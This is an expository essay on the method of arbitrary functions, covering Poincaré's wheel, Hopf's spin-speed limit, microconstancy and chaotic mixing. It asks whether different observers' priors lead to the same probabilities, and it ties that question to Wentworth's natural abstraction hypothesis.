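# The method of arbitrary functions, chaos, and probabilities that hardly depend on the observer

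## Why an argument about abstraction needs a probability distribution

The method of arbitrary functions is a family of proofs about probability in deterministic systems, where the full starting state fixes everything that happens afterwards. The usual example is a spinning wheel with alternating red and black arcs. Two people may assign quite different probabilities to how hard the next push will be, yet both give red a probability of about one half. The proofs show that a wide class of probability distributions over the starting state leads to nearly the same probabilities for the outcomes. The idea goes back to Johannes von Kries and Henri Poincaré in the late nineteenth century, and Eberhard Hopf developed it in the 1930s.

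The method also bears on a newer idea, the natural abstraction hypothesis, which the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth developed. The hypothesis is that very different minds in the same world will come to use roughly the same high-level concepts, because only a little information about any part of the world reaches the rest of it. The argument for this is probabilistic, so it requires a probability distribution. If different minds may use different distributions, they may not arrive at the same concepts.

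### What survives at a distance

The core claim of Wentworth's *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) is that, for most physical systems, the information relevant far away has many fewer dimensions than the system itself. A gear contains an enormous number of moving atoms, but predicting the rest of the gearbox takes only one number, the gear's angle. A low-dimensional variable like this is a summary if it carries all the information about a system that is relevant far away or much later. If balls bounce in a closed box without losing energy, for example, their number, their total energy and the volume of the box stay useful for prediction indefinitely, while everything else about their positions and speeds soon becomes useless.

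Wentworth also claims that these summaries are the concepts people already use, and that a wide variety of minds will learn them. In *Natural Abstractions*, Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) reviewed the theorems then available. The theorems concerned the information, and none implied that different minds would learn the same summaries.

Detail gets lost because many layers of matter lie between a system and anything distant, and each layer adds noise. Wentworth's *Public Static* points out that when someone types "4+3" into a computer, the exact voltages on the chip make no difference to anything more than a few microns away, and only the numbers get through. Wentworth's *The Telephone Theorem* generalizes this. Information about an original message can never increase as it passes down a chain, and it cannot fall below zero, so it must level off. The information that remains in the long run is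 what each layer transmits almost perfectly.

Chan, Lang and Jenner explain "noise" as the influence of other variables "that we aren't tracking", so what counts as noise depends partly on who is doing the tracking.

### Two coins and a joint distribution

"Information" has an exact meaning in these arguments. The mutual information between two variables X and Y measures how far knowledge of one improves predictions of the other, in bits:

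I(X;Y) = Σ P(x,y) log₂ [ P(x,y) / (P(x) P(y)) ]

The sum runs over every pair of values. P(x,y) is the joint distribution, the probability of each pair occurring together, and P(x) and P(y) are the probabilities of each value regardless of the other. If the variables are independent, the fraction equals 1 for every pair and the sum is zero.

Suppose a machine with two settings stamps two coins. On setting A it makes coins that land heads nine times in ten, and on setting B, one time in ten. One coin goes to London and the other to Tokyo, and someone tosses each once. How much an observer can learn about the Tokyo toss from the London toss depends on the observer's prior, the probability distribution the observer holds before seeing the evidence.

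| Prior probability of setting A | Both heads | One of each | Both tails | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.410 | 0.180 | 0.410 | 0.32 bits |
| 99% | 0.802 | 0.180 | 0.018 | 0.003 bits |
| 100% | 0.810 | 0.180 | 0.010 | 0 bits |

The coins and the machine are the same in every row. Only the observer changes, and the mutual information drops from a third of a bit to zero.

The argument also needs conditional independence. Two variables are independent given a third, S, when P(x,y|s) = P(x|s) P(y|s) for every value s. Once an observer knows the machine's setting, they can learn nothing more about the Tokyo toss from the London one, so the setting serves as the summary. This holds in all three rows, but it still presupposes a distribution over tosses for each setting. Someone who suspected that both coins shared a further fault, not recorded in the setting, would not accept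 the factorisation.

The current formal version of the theory has the same ingredients. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, call a summary natural when the parts of a system are independent given the summary and each part alone is enough to work out the summary. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. We can work out the temperature from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and given the temperature, the molecular details of well-separated chunks are independent.

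Wentworth and Lorell's worked example shows how much the prior can matter. A woman flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes the median result, heads or tails, then repeats the process with the same coin. Wentworth and Lorell calculate that, given the second batch, the uncertainty about the median of the first is only 0.058 bits, so the two medians nearly always agree. They assume for simplicity that every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, and most of the 0.058 bits comes from the narrow band of biases near one half, where the median could go either way. An observer who began almost certain that the coin was fair would put nearly all the probability in that band and get a figure close to one full bit, so the second batch would hardly help that observer predict the median of the first.

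These works all make the distribution explicit. *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise* starts from a probability distribution, and the gas model in *Public Static* includes the molecules, their forces, and a distribution representing "our knowledge" of how the molecules began. Wentworth and Lorell make the demanding assumption that their two agents already make identical predictions about the things both observe. According to *minimal motivation of natural latents*, arguably small differences between the agents' predictions can sometimes make the theorems fail badly, although the agents could in principle settle such differences by experiment.

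### Whose distribution is it?

Suppose that the laws of physics are deterministic. An observer who knew the full state of the world would give probability one to a single history and zero to every other. Under that distribution, the mutual information between any two things is zero, even between the two halves of a gear or between a thermometer and the air around it. Everything is independent given any summary, including an empty one. The natural abstraction claim would then be trivially true, so it has content only for an observer who is ignorant of something.

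Daniel Filan pressed Wentworth on this in *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 interview on AXRP, Filan's podcast about AI safety research. He asked why anything inside a deterministic universe would be uncertain about how things started if everything can in principle be inferred from everything else.

Wentworth's first answer was that instruments have limited precision. The lines on a ruler are only so close together, and a good eye might estimate another tenth of a millimetre between them. Nobody can see whether a billiard ball is at one spot or a nanometre away, but after enough collisions that nanometre matters. Filan restated this as the observer trying to invert a many-to-one function, since many different states of the balls leave the observer in the same mental state. He then questioned where such a function could come from, because he accepts the many-worlds account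 of quantum mechanics, in which two different states of the universe never evolve into the same state. Wentworth replied that the function maps the state of a system to someone's observations of it, so the system's own evolution can still be one-to-one.

But the observer is a physical system too. Filan said that if the late positions of the balls depend so delicately on the early ones, then the balls are in effect measuring each other very precisely, and he asked why his own brain wasn't doing equally well. Wentworth granted that a world in which someone happened to start out with a perfect record of the balls would be coherent, but people don't find themselves in that position. One could show this by having Filan guess where the balls are, having someone else measure them to the nanometre, and computing the mutual information between the guesses and the measurements.

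He also denied that delicate dependence makes for good measurement. Suppose a state is a number written in binary, and we observe only its first ten digits. After one step, the ten digits we observe depend on the first eleven digits of the original state. After two steps they depend on the first twelve, and eventually on the first hundred, which is more than ten digits can record.

Wentworth's other answer was that one body has too few atoms to encode both their own state and the state of everything else, unless everything else has some extremely simple structure. Filan's body contains some tens of moles of atoms (corrected to thousands in the transcript), and the rest of the universe contains far more. Filan asked whether the universe might have such a structure, since thermodynamics seems to give it a low-entropy beginning, and such a state would seem easy to encode. Wentworth said he did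 not know of any result showing this.

Filan was right that standard explanations of the second law of thermodynamics assume a low-entropy beginning. This weakens the argument less than it might seem to, because low entropy means that comparatively few microscopic arrangements fit the large-scale description, and that is still far too many for a brain to choose among.

Wentworth's answers make a good case that any observer inside the world will be ignorant of most of it, but they do not establish which probability distribution should represent that ignorance. Measuring a ball's position to a tenth of a millimetre confines it to a short interval without determining how to spread probability within that interval. Two careful people with the same ruler could spread it differently, and the collisions will magnify the detail within the interval, which is exactly where they disagree. *Testing The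 Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* requires only "any uncertainty in initial conditions", however small, so it in effect assumes that the choice of distribution makes no difference.

### Carrying a density forward

Albert Einstein wrote to the philosopher Karl Popper that Popper was wrong to think probability had no place in a deterministic description of the world, citing the theory of gases and Brownian motion, the jittering of small particles in a fluid. *On the foundations of statistical mechanics* (2024), which quotes the letter, gives two usual reasons for using probability. Either a system has a vast number of variables and only a few are accessible or interesting, or it is chaotic, so that small uncertainties about its initial state grow exponentially.

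An initial condition is the full starting state of a system. A density is a function that spreads probability over a continuous range of initial conditions. The area under its curve between two points is the probability that the true value lies between them. A prior over a continuous quantity is usually a density. An outcome partition divides the final states into the results someone cares about, such as red and black.

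After that, no further chance enters. The laws determine where each possible starting point moves, and its share of the probability moves with it. The Perron–Frobenius operator is the rule that turns one density into the next.

A small example shows it at work. Take a number between 0 and 1, double it, and drop the whole part if there is one, so that 0.3 becomes 0.6, then 0.2, then 0.4. In binary this deletes the first digit and shifts the others up, which is just what happens in Wentworth's ten-digit illustration. (Unlike billiards, the map sends two starting points to the same place. Its merit is that the arithmetic is short.) The points that land on x are x/2 and (x+1)/2, and doubling stretches the line so that the density thins by half. The new density is therefore

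ρ_new(x) = ½ ρ(x/2) + ½ ρ((x+1)/2)

Suppose the outcome partition divides the line into its left and right halves. One observer starts with the density 2x, which puts more weight on the right and gives the left half a probability of 1/4. A second observer starts with the mirror image, 2(1 − x), and gives the left half 3/4. After one step, the first observer's density is x + ½ and the left half has probability 3/8. After two steps, the probability is 7/16. After n steps, the density is 1 + (2x − 1)/2ⁿ, which flattens as n grows, and the left half has probability ½ − 1/(4·2ⁿ). By the tenth step, the two observers' probabilities are 0.49976 and 0.50024. These probabilities began a factor of three apart and converged without either observer learning anything or revising their starting density.

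Simulations show the same thing for less tidy densities. In *Chaos and Stochastic Models in Physics* (2016), this map doubles the width of the interval occupied by a batch of points at each step, and the density is nearly flat after about a dozen steps. *Probabilistic Properties of Delay Differential Equations* (2019) follows a million starting values through a simple deterministic map, then does the same from a different initial density, and both runs settle into the same final distribution.

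A third observer can break the agreement by spreading probability evenly over only the numbers whose eleventh binary digit is 0. After ten doublings, that digit has moved to the front, so this observer is certain that the number is in the left half. The observer's initial density covers more than a thousand separate intervals. Most people would call that an unreasonable belief about a number they had only glanced at, but explaining why is harder.

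Butterfield (2011), in *Less is Different*, finds the method of arbitrary functions an attractive way to reconcile probabilities other than 0 and 1 with underlying determinism. *Reviving Frequentism* (2021) is more cautious, because the shape of the initial density must be justified by facts that are not themselves probabilities. Otherwise, the method explains probabilities in terms of other probabilities. The same paper accepts, however, that in repeatable processes the outcome probabilities are robust to many changes in the initial density. Philosophers disagree about whether the method gives objective probability a physical foundation. *Quantum Probability via the Method of Arbitrary Functions* (2024) counts Abrams, Strevens, Rosenthal and Hoefer among those who think it does, and de Canson among the critics.

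The method of arbitrary functions is attractive for natural abstraction because it might remove the need to choose a particular probability density. If every reasonable density gives the same outcome statistics, two minds could hold quite different priors over the molecules of a gas and still get the same statistics for everything about it that either could notice later.

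## Poincaré's wheel and Hopf's faster spins

The simplest theorem of this kind concerns a wheel with N equal arcs, alternately red and black, and a fixed pointer that marks where it stops. Let x be the stopping position, an angle from 0 to 2π. An observer who does not know how hard the wheel was pushed assigns a probability density f(x) to the stopping positions. The theorem assumes only that the absolute value of the slope of f never exceeds some number M. If N is large enough, the probability of red must be close to one half.

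### Comparing neighbouring arcs

Each arc has width w = 2π/N. Pair every red arc with the black arc that follows it, and match each point x in the red arc with the point x + w, which has the same position within the black arc. Between x and x + w the density can rise or fall by at most Mw. The area under the curve over the red arc therefore differs from the area over the black arc by at most Mw × w. There are N/2 pairs, so

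|P(red) − P(black)| ≤ (N/2) × Mw² = 2π²M/N

The two probabilities add up to 1, so each is away from one half by half of their difference:

|P(red) − ½| ≤ π²M/N

Suppose N is 36, so that each arc spans ten degrees, and an observer assigns the stopping point x the density (1 + cos x)/(2π). This observer thinks the wheel will probably stop near x = 0 and hardly ever on the opposite side. The density's slope is at most 1/(2π), or about 0.16, so the error is at most π/72, or about 0.044. The actual error is zero because the 18 red arcs are evenly spaced, and the values of a cosine at 18 evenly spaced points around the circle sum to zero.

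The density (1 + sin 18x)/2π, by contrast, rises and falls 18 times around the circle, exactly in step with the colours, with a crest on every red arc and a trough on every black one. The probability of red is then ½ + 1/π, or about 0.82.

| Density on a wheel with 36 arcs | Steepest slope | Bound on the error | Probability of red |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1 + cos x)/2π | 0.16 | 0.044 | 0.50 |
| (1 + sin 17x)/2π | 2.71 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
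| (1 + sin 18x)/2π | 2.86 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| (2/π) sin² 18x on red arcs, zero on black | 11.5 | 3.1 | 1.00 |

The theorem gives no information about the last three densities, because their bounds exceed one half. The density with 17 ripples is almost as steep as the one with 18, yet it gives red a probability of exactly one half. Its ripples gradually shift out of alignment with the colours, adding as much probability to black on one side of the wheel as to red on the other. A gentle slope is therefore sufficient, but not necessary, for red to have a probability close to one half.

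### For each density a wheel, for each wheel a density

It matters whether the density or the wheel is chosen first. If a slope limit M and a tolerance ε are fixed first, then on any wheel with more than π²M/ε arcs, the probability of red is within ε of one half for every density that respects the limit. For densities no steeper than the one with 18 ripples, and a tolerance of one percentage point, 2,828 arcs are enough.

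For any fixed wheel, some density makes red certain. On a wheel with N arcs, one such density is (2/π) sin²(Nx/2) on the red arcs and zero on the black ones, a smooth curve whose slope never exceeds N/π. Adding arcs doesn't rule out such densities, but it does require them to be steeper.

In *Less is Different*, Butterfield writes both statements in logical notation and treats the switch in the order of their quantifiers as central to the example. In his version of the theorem, N is chosen after the density, so different densities might need different wheels. The bound above is stronger, because one N works for every density with slopes up to M. Two observers need this stronger form because they are looking at the same wheel. If both their densities have slopes up to M, their probabilities for red differ by at most 2π²M/N, even if one expects the wheel to stop at the top and the other at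 the bottom.

### From von Kries to Fréchet

In *Principles of the Probability Calculus* (1886), the German physiologist Johannes von Kries tried to do without the principle of indifference, the rule that cases are equally probable if we know of no reason to favour any of them. He instead based probability on ranges (*Spielräume*), roughly the share of possible starting conditions that lead to an outcome. Rosenthal (2016), in *Johannes von Kries's Range Conception, the Method of Arbitrary Functions*, stresses how close this conception is to the later mathematics. According to *Poincaré's Odds* (Mazliak 2012), a history of Poincaré's writings on probability, Henri Poincaré knew nothing of von Kries's work.

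One reason Poincaré distrusted the principle of indifference was a problem posed by the mathematician Joseph Bertrand, who asked for the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of the equilateral triangle inscribed in it. If we choose the chord's two ends at random, the answer is 1/3. If we choose its distance from the centre at random, the answer is 1/2. Both methods treat the cases as equally probable, but they count different cases. In *Science and Hypothesis*, Poincaré concluded that every calculation of a probability starts from a convention that is partly arbitrary. He thought the calculations worth making are those that give the same result for any continuous convention, meaning one whose density has no sudden jumps.

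Butterfield dates the method to Poincaré's 1896 textbook on probability. Mazliak finds the roulette argument in an 1899 essay that became a chapter of *Science and Hypothesis*, but he suggests that the textbook may contain the beginnings of it. Poincaré noticed, while deriving the bell-shaped law of measurement errors in the textbook, that the prior probability of the quantity being measured had dropped out of the answer.

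His first illustration was the minor planets, the asteroids between Mars and Jupiter. An asteroid that starts at longitude b and moves at an average rate a has longitude at + b after time t. Nobody knows how the asteroids began, so Poincaré put an arbitrary continuous density over a and b together. He showed that, whatever the density, the average of sin(at + b) shrinks towards zero as t grows, and so do the averages of the sines and cosines of every multiple of the angle. The distribution of the asteroids around the zodiac therefore approaches a uniform one. This happens because slight differences in speed add up. Two asteroids that start together and differ by a hundredth of a degree a day will be on opposite sides of the sky after 18,000 days, or about 49 years.

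Poincaré also recognized the exception. If every asteroid had begun at exactly the longitude its speed required, they would all be in the same place today, though they would scatter again within a few years. On a chart of a against b, their starting points would lie along a tightly wound spiral. He dismissed this arrangement because he saw no sufficient reason for an unknown cause to have acted along such a regular and complicated curve.

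For roulette, Poincaré compared neighbouring compartments, much as in the proof above, but he used the highest and lowest values of the density over each red-black pair instead of a limit on the density's slope. The English text gives his wheel 37 compartments, so red and black can't alternate all the way round. The unpaired compartment adds at most half its own probability to the error.

Mazliak calls Poincaré's writing on this subject somewhat sloppy. Poincaré assumed only that his densities were continuous and then differentiated them freely. Émile Borel's 1909 textbook, which seems to have been the first to present arbitrary functions as a general method, pointed out that continuity was sufficient for the proof. Maurice Fréchet went further in 1921 and asked only that the density be Riemann-integrable, which allows it some jumps. The reason is easy to see from the pairs of arcs. If f_max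 and f_min are the highest and lowest values of the density over a pair, which has width 2w, then

|P(red) − ½| ≤ ¼ × the sum over pairs of 2w(f_max − f_min)

The sum is the area between two staircases, one just above the curve and one just below it. A function is Riemann-integrable when that area shrinks to zero as the steps get narrower, so the probability of red must tend to one half.

Borel's and Fréchet's weaker conditions do not limit how many arcs a particular observer might need. A continuous density can be arbitrarily steep, so no single wheel gives a probability near one half for every continuous density. Each observer's probability would still approach one half as the number of arcs increased.

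Fréchet had taken up the problem after reading a paper by the Czech mathematician Bohuslav Hostinský on Buffon's needle. In this puzzle, someone drops a needle of length l onto a table ruled with parallel lines a distance d apart, with d greater than l. A needle at an angle θ to the lines crosses one if its centre is within (l/2) sin θ of that line, which happens for a fraction (l/d) sin θ of the possible positions. The average of sin θ over all angles is 2/π, so the probability of a crossing is 2l/(πd). A needle half as long as the gap crosses a line about 32% of the time.

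The usual solution to Buffon's needle problem assumes that the needle's centre is equally likely to land anywhere. Hostinský objected in 1917 that a real table has edges. A needle that comes down near the edge may fall off, so a patch at the edge and an equal patch in the middle can't have the same probability. He therefore assumed an unknown density with bounded slopes for the position of the centre, but still took all angles to be equally likely. He then divided the space of positions and angles into many small cells of equal volume, in each of which the same fraction of the volume, 2l/πd, corresponds to a crossing. If the table keeps its size while the lines get closer together and the needle shrinks in proportion, the cells become smaller and the density becomes nearly flat within each of them. The probability of a crossing then tends to 2l/πd, whatever the density.

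### Spinning faster

A real wheel has a fixed number of arcs, so a theorem about increasing N describes it only indirectly. Eberhard Hopf kept the number of arcs fixed and increased the speed of the spin. Engel (1992), in *Hopf's Approach*, calls him the main developer of the method.

Suppose that friction slows the wheel at a constant rate α from an initial speed ω. It stops after a time ω/α, and its average speed over that time is ω/2, so the total angle it turns through is

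θ = ω²/2α

The initial speed has to rise by about αw/ω to carry the wheel one arc further, a distance w. This increase is smaller for faster spins.

For example, take a wheel with 36 arcs that slows by 0.1 revolutions per second every second. If it starts at 1 revolution per second, it turns 5 times before it stops, and an extra 0.0028 revolutions per second would carry it one arc further. If it starts at 2 revolutions per second, it turns 20 times, and an extra 0.0014 is enough. Doubling the speed halves the width of the band of speeds that leads to any one arc. For the density over speeds, this has the same effect as doubling the number of arcs.

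Suppose a very steady machine spins the wheel at speeds that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.0014 revolutions per second. If the machine is set to 1 revolution per second, someone could centre the curve on a red band and give red a probability of about 0.68. At 2 revolutions per second, the highest probability they could give red is 0.504. At 4 revolutions per second, it exceeds 0.5 by about one part in a billion.

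Hopf's theorem starts with an arbitrary density over initial speeds and shifts the whole density towards higher speeds by a constant C. As C increases, the distribution of stopping positions around the circle approaches uniformity. Hopf also allowed the friction to depend on the angle already turned, as it would on an unbalanced wheel.

In *Note on Deduced Probability Distributions* (1938), Richard von Mises gave a short proof for friction that depends only on speed. He converted the density over speeds into a density over the number of turns, whose total variation is the sum of all its rises and falls. He then superimposed all the turns on one circle and showed that the resulting density can't differ between any two stopping positions by more than this total variation. At higher speeds, the same spread of speeds covers more turns, which stretches the density over turns sideways. Its area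 stays at 1, so the curve gets lower and its total variation falls.

To prove the theorem, Hopf had to assume that friction divided by speed tends to zero as the speed increases, which is true of constant braking. The theorem fails if friction is proportional to speed, as it roughly is for a wheel turning slowly in oil. The total angle is then proportional to the initial speed, so the band of initial speeds for one arc has the same width at every speed. Adding a constant to all the initial speeds would rotate the distribution of stopping positions around the wheel without flattening it.

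Other limits also give a uniform distribution in the oil. The mathematician A. H. Copeland had left the distribution of speeds alone and let the friction tend to zero, which does narrow every speed band. Multiplying all the speeds by a growing factor works too, because it spreads them out as well as raising them. A general theorem in *A road to randomness in physical systems* (1992), the book that contains Engel's chapter, covers most applications of Hopf's method in this way. If a random quantity X has a density, the fractional part of tX approaches a uniform distribution between 0 and 1 as the number t increases.

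### Microconstancy and the strike ratio

In *Probability Out Of Determinism*, the philosopher Michael Strevens names the features of the wheel that these proofs rely on. Each initial speed leads to red or black, and on a chart of speeds the two outcomes form alternating bands that get narrower towards the fast end. Any small range of speeds that still contains several bands is half red and half black. Strevens calls the dynamics microconstant when every small but not too small range of initial conditions contains the same proportion leading to a given outcome. He calls this proportion the strike ratio, which here is one half for red. If a third of the wheel's arcs were red, the strike ratio would be one third. A wheel that wobbled as it turned might not be microconstant.

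Microconstancy and the strike ratio depend only on how the wheel works. The remaining condition is that the density over speeds must be macroperiodic, meaning nearly flat across any range as narrow as the bands. On the 36-arc wheel at 1 revolution per second, a neighbouring red and black band together cover about 0.0056 revolutions per second. A density that hardly changes over that range is macroperiodic there, even if it has a sharp peak by everyday standards.

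The comparison of neighbouring arcs carries over to any strike ratio. Divide the range of speeds into cells of width u, each with a proportion p of its speeds leading to red. In the worst case, the density takes its highest value f_max at every red-producing speed in the cell and its lowest value f_min at all the others. The probability of red within the cell is then p × u × f_max. Macroperiodicity would have given it p times the cell's whole probability, and the difference comes to p(1 − p)u(f_max − f_min). Adding up the cells gives

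|P(red) − p| ≤ p(1 − p) × the sum over cells of u(f_max − f_min)

When p is one half, this is Fréchet's version of the bound, except that it uses speeds instead of stopping positions. Hostinský's argument has the same structure in three dimensions, two for the position of the needle's centre and one for its angle. The strike ratio for a crossing is 2l/πd. The π comes from the geometry of the needle and the lines, so different densities over landing places give the same value.

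Strevens points out that microconstancy depends on how the initial conditions are measured. The bands on the wheel all have equal width when measured by the angle turned, but not when measured by speed. This makes little difference here because neighbouring bands have almost the same width on either scale.

### Several spins at once

Someone who bets on a wheel cares about sequences as well as single spins. Even if each spin has a probability of one half of landing on red, the second spin could always land on the same color as the first. Most uses of probability also require the spins to be independent.

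The speeds of two spins can be plotted on a plane, with the first along one axis and the second along the other. The bands cross to form a fine grid of rectangles, and each two-by-two block contains one rectangle for each pair of results: red-red, red-black, black-red and black-black. If the joint density of the two speeds is nearly flat across every block, each pair of results has a probability of about one quarter, as independence requires. With three spins, each block has eight parts, and so on.

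Strevens stresses how little this assumes, because the speeds themselves may be far from independent. Suppose a croupier's first speed varies around 1 revolution per second with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the second speed equals the first plus a bell-curve error with a standard deviation of 0.01. The correlation between the two speeds is 0.995. But the error covers several bands, so the joint density is smooth on the scale of the grid, and the two colours agree half the time, to within any measurable difference. The croupier's consistency measurably affects the results only if the error shrinks to the width of a band. With an error of 0.0014 revolutions per second, the colours agree about 62% of the time, and with no error they always agree. Even then, each spin taken alone gives red with probability one half, so the joint density has to be smooth as well as the densities for the separate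 spins.

Borel had raised the same issue about the asteroids in 1906, and Mazliak describes how he dealt with it. Borel asked for the probability that all n asteroids lie in one half of the zodiac, chosen in advance. If they are independent, the answer is 1/2ⁿ. Poincaré had more or less taken independence for granted, which Borel thought questionable because the asteroids plainly influence one another. Without assuming independence, Borel gave the n motions an arbitrary joint density and showed that the probability still tends over time to 1/2ⁿ, the value for independent asteroids.

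The theorem in *A road to randomness in physical systems* also covers this case, since X can be a list of n quantities with any joint density. As t grows, the distribution of the fractional parts of tX approaches the uniform distribution on an n-dimensional cube, in which the coordinates are independent of one another.

Independence makes a common betting strategy useless. Players who have seen six reds in a row often bet on black, because seven reds in a row are rare. Poincaré replied that six reds followed by a black are just as rare, but players don't notice them. Both sequences have a probability of 1/128.

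### Real speeds and infinite ones

Hopf's theorem describes what happens as speeds increase without limit, but a croupier can spin a wheel only so fast. Strevens therefore doubts that the limit has anything to do with the probability of red on a real wheel. He argues that this probability depends on how the wheel behaves at the speeds people actually give it.

His objection is strongest for densities that ripple. Suppose that a density over speeds near 1 revolution per second peaks on the red bands and dips on the black ones, giving red a probability of 0.82. If the whole curve moved up to 2 revolutions per second, each ripple would cover two red bands and two black ones, and red's advantage would vanish. Hopf's theorem implies that the advantage must vanish eventually, but a gambler facing the slow wheel would still lose money by treating red and black as equally likely. Macroperiodicity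 is still required at any actual speed, although in the limit the distribution need only have a density (which, as Strevens notes, is already an assumption).

Butterfield replies in *Less is Different* that the limit theorems come with information about how quickly the probabilities converge, which can show that realistic speeds are fast enough. One can also avoid limits by modelling a particular wheel and calculating how much the density could vary without disturbing the result. He thinks a wheel with about 50 arcs gets close enough to equal probabilities for a casino to profit. If the casino's owners were worried about an awkward density, they could use 200 arcs or spin the wheel two or three times faster.

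Von Mises had already tried a calculation of this kind. He imagined a billiard ball running around a circular channel against constant resistance. All initial speeds in some range were equally likely, so that the ball made between 8.1 and 12.1 revolutions. He divided the channel into two halves and found that the ball would stop in the first half with probability 0.506. He thought this was too far above 0.5 for a fair game and supposed that other circumstances must make real games more uniform.

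But much of that excess comes from having only two arcs. If the same channel had 36 alternating arcs, the same range of speeds would give red a probability of about 0.5004. No casino would offer bets on a wheel with two large arcs and a spin of ten turns, so von Mises's example is weak evidence against the method. It shows that convergence can be slow enough to matter, and that the calculation has to be done for each device.

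The arithmetic is easy when the density over the number of turns rises to a single peak and then falls. On each side of the peak, the bands become less probable with distance, so the surpluses of red over black and of black over red largely cancel. The total difference between red and black can't exceed the probability of the most probable band, so the probability of red differs from one half by at most half that amount. This bound holds at every speed and for any number of arcs, and it doesn't require taking a limit.

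At 5 revolutions per second, the lower end of the range that Butterfield considers realistic, one band for the same 36-arc wheel with the same braking is 0.00056 revolutions per second wide. If the speeds follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 revolutions per second, the most probable band has a probability of about 0.0022, and the probability of red lies between 0.4989 and 0.5011. To shift the probability of red by five percentage points with a single-peaked density, the croupier would have to hit one particular band at least one time in ten, which requires controlling the speed to about one part in 9,000.

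Convergence is much faster for smoother densities than these bounds suggest. In one example, Poincaré averaged sin(nu) over an unknown number u, where n is a large whole number. He showed that if u's density can be differentiated K times and its K-th derivative stays below some limit, the average shrinks at least as fast as 1/nᴷ. This is why the bell curves above gave errors of a billionth at modest speeds. Hlawka's *Gleichverteilung und die willkürlichen Funktionen von Poincare* (1998) reworks Poincaré's and Hopf's examples using discrepancy, a measure of how far a finite set of points is from being evenly spread.

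Butterfield's reply therefore succeeds for densities with one or a few peaks. If a density has k peaks, the bound is k times as large. To give red a probability of 0.82 on the fast wheel without putting more than 0.0044 on any one band (twice the peak value for the bell curve), an observer would need a density with more than 140 separate peaks, nearly all on red bands. Only an argument about which densities are reasonable could exclude such a density, because the rate of convergence can't, and neither can Hopf's limit at 5 revolutions per second.

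## What chaos and mixing add

On a roulette wheel, the bands of starting speeds that lead to red and black get narrower only if someone adds arcs or pushes harder, whereas in a chaotic system the bands of initial conditions that lead to each outcome get narrower as time passes. Butterfield's *Less is Different* covers both cases with one definition. A family of maps from initial conditions to outcomes, one for each value of a number λ, is statistically stable if, as λ grows, every initial density in some wide class leads to the same distribution of outcomes. For Hopf's wheel, λ is the amount added to the speed, and for a system that applies the same rule repeatedly, it is the number of steps.

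### Doubling a number n times

Under the doubling map (double a number and drop the whole part), 2ⁿ different starting points land on the same x after n steps, one in each of 2ⁿ equal cells: x/2ⁿ, (x+1)/2ⁿ, and so on. Each cell has stretched to 2ⁿ times its width, which thins its density by the same factor. The density after n steps is therefore

ρₙ(x) = (1/2ⁿ) × the sum of ρ((x + j)/2ⁿ) over j = 0, 1, …, 2ⁿ − 1

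This is the average of the initial density over 2ⁿ evenly spaced points. The average over the whole line is exactly 1, because the total probability is 1, so the only question is how far the sampled average can stray from it. Suppose the slope of ρ never exceeds M. Within a cell, the density at the sampled point differs from the density at any other point by at most M times the distance between them. That distance averages at most half the cell's width, or 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, and reaches this value when the sampled point is at the end of its cell. Hence

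|ρₙ(x) − 1| ≤ M/2ⁿ⁺¹

For the initial density 2x, M is 2 and the bound is 1/2ⁿ. The density calculated earlier, 1 + (2x − 1)/2ⁿ, differs from 1 by exactly this amount at both ends of the line, so no smaller bound could hold for every density with the same slope limit.

Each step deletes the first binary digit, so after n steps digit n + 1 of the starting number comes first and determines whether the point is in the left half (0) or the right half (1). The starting numbers therefore fall into 2ⁿ⁺¹ equal bands that alternate between left and right. These bands are like the arcs of Poincaré's wheel, except that their number doubles at every step and passes two million after 20 steps. Comparing neighbouring bands as before shows that the probability that the point is in the left half after n steps is within M/2ⁿ⁺³ of one half.

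Precise measurement delays the convergence only slightly. If an observer measures the starting number and adopts a triangular density that falls to zero a thousandth on either side of the measured value, the density's slope is a million. The bound then guarantees a density within 1% of uniform after 26 steps, though 12 are enough. An instrument a million times more precise would add only about 20 steps. For Poincaré's asteroids, whose separations grow in proportion to time, the same improvement in measuring the speeds would make the wait a million times longer.

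### Sensitivity, ergodicity, mixing and convergence

Discussions of chaos often treat four distinct properties as one. One of them is sensitive dependence on initial conditions, which a system has if, arbitrarily close to every starting point, there is another whose path later gets at least some fixed distance away. This is a weak property. If we repeatedly double a positive number, keeping the whole part, errors double at every step, but every path goes to infinity. *What Are the New Implications of Chaos for Unpredictability?* (Werndl 2009) uses maps of this kind to show that rapidly growing errors are not enough for chaos.

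The other properties involve an invariant distribution, which is one that the motion leaves unchanged. The uniform distribution is invariant for the doubling map. An invariant distribution μ gives each region A a probability μ(A). The system is ergodic if almost every path eventually visits every region A with μ(A) > 0. In the long run, a typical path then spends a fraction μ(A) of its time in A.

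Ergodicity does not make observers agree about any particular moment. Suppose a dial turns by the same irrational fraction of a circle at each step. In the long run, its pointer spends a fraction of time in each arc proportional to the arc's length. But an observer's probability density for the pointer's position turns with the dial without spreading out.

Mixing is stronger. Let T⁻ⁿ(B) be the set of starting points that are in B after n steps. The system is mixing if, for all regions A and B,

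μ(T⁻ⁿ(B) ∩ A) → μ(B) μ(A) as n grows

Werndl compares this to a drop of ink spreading through a glass of water. Some observers know only that the system started in A, and spread probability over A in proportion to μ. Dividing both sides by μ(A) shows that their probability for the system being in B at a late time is close to μ(B), whatever A was. Weighted combinations of such regions can approximate any density, so every observer with a density relative to μ ends up with the same probability for B.

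The fourth property is this convergence of densities, which can be strong or weak. Under the doubling map, a smooth density converges to the uniform density at every point. Mixing alone guarantees only that the probability of each fixed region converges.

| System | Sensitive dependence | Ergodic | Mixing | Do smooth densities come to agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling, whole part dropped | yes | yes | yes | yes |
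| Doubling, whole part kept | yes | no | no | no |
| Dial turning by an irrational fraction | no | yes | no | no |
| Poincaré's asteroids | yes | no | no | about longitude, but not speed |

Even with mixing, no fixed number of steps is enough to bring every observer's probability for B close to the same value. For any number of steps n, some observer could have started with all their probability on the points that will be in B after n steps, just as some density makes red certain on any given wheel.

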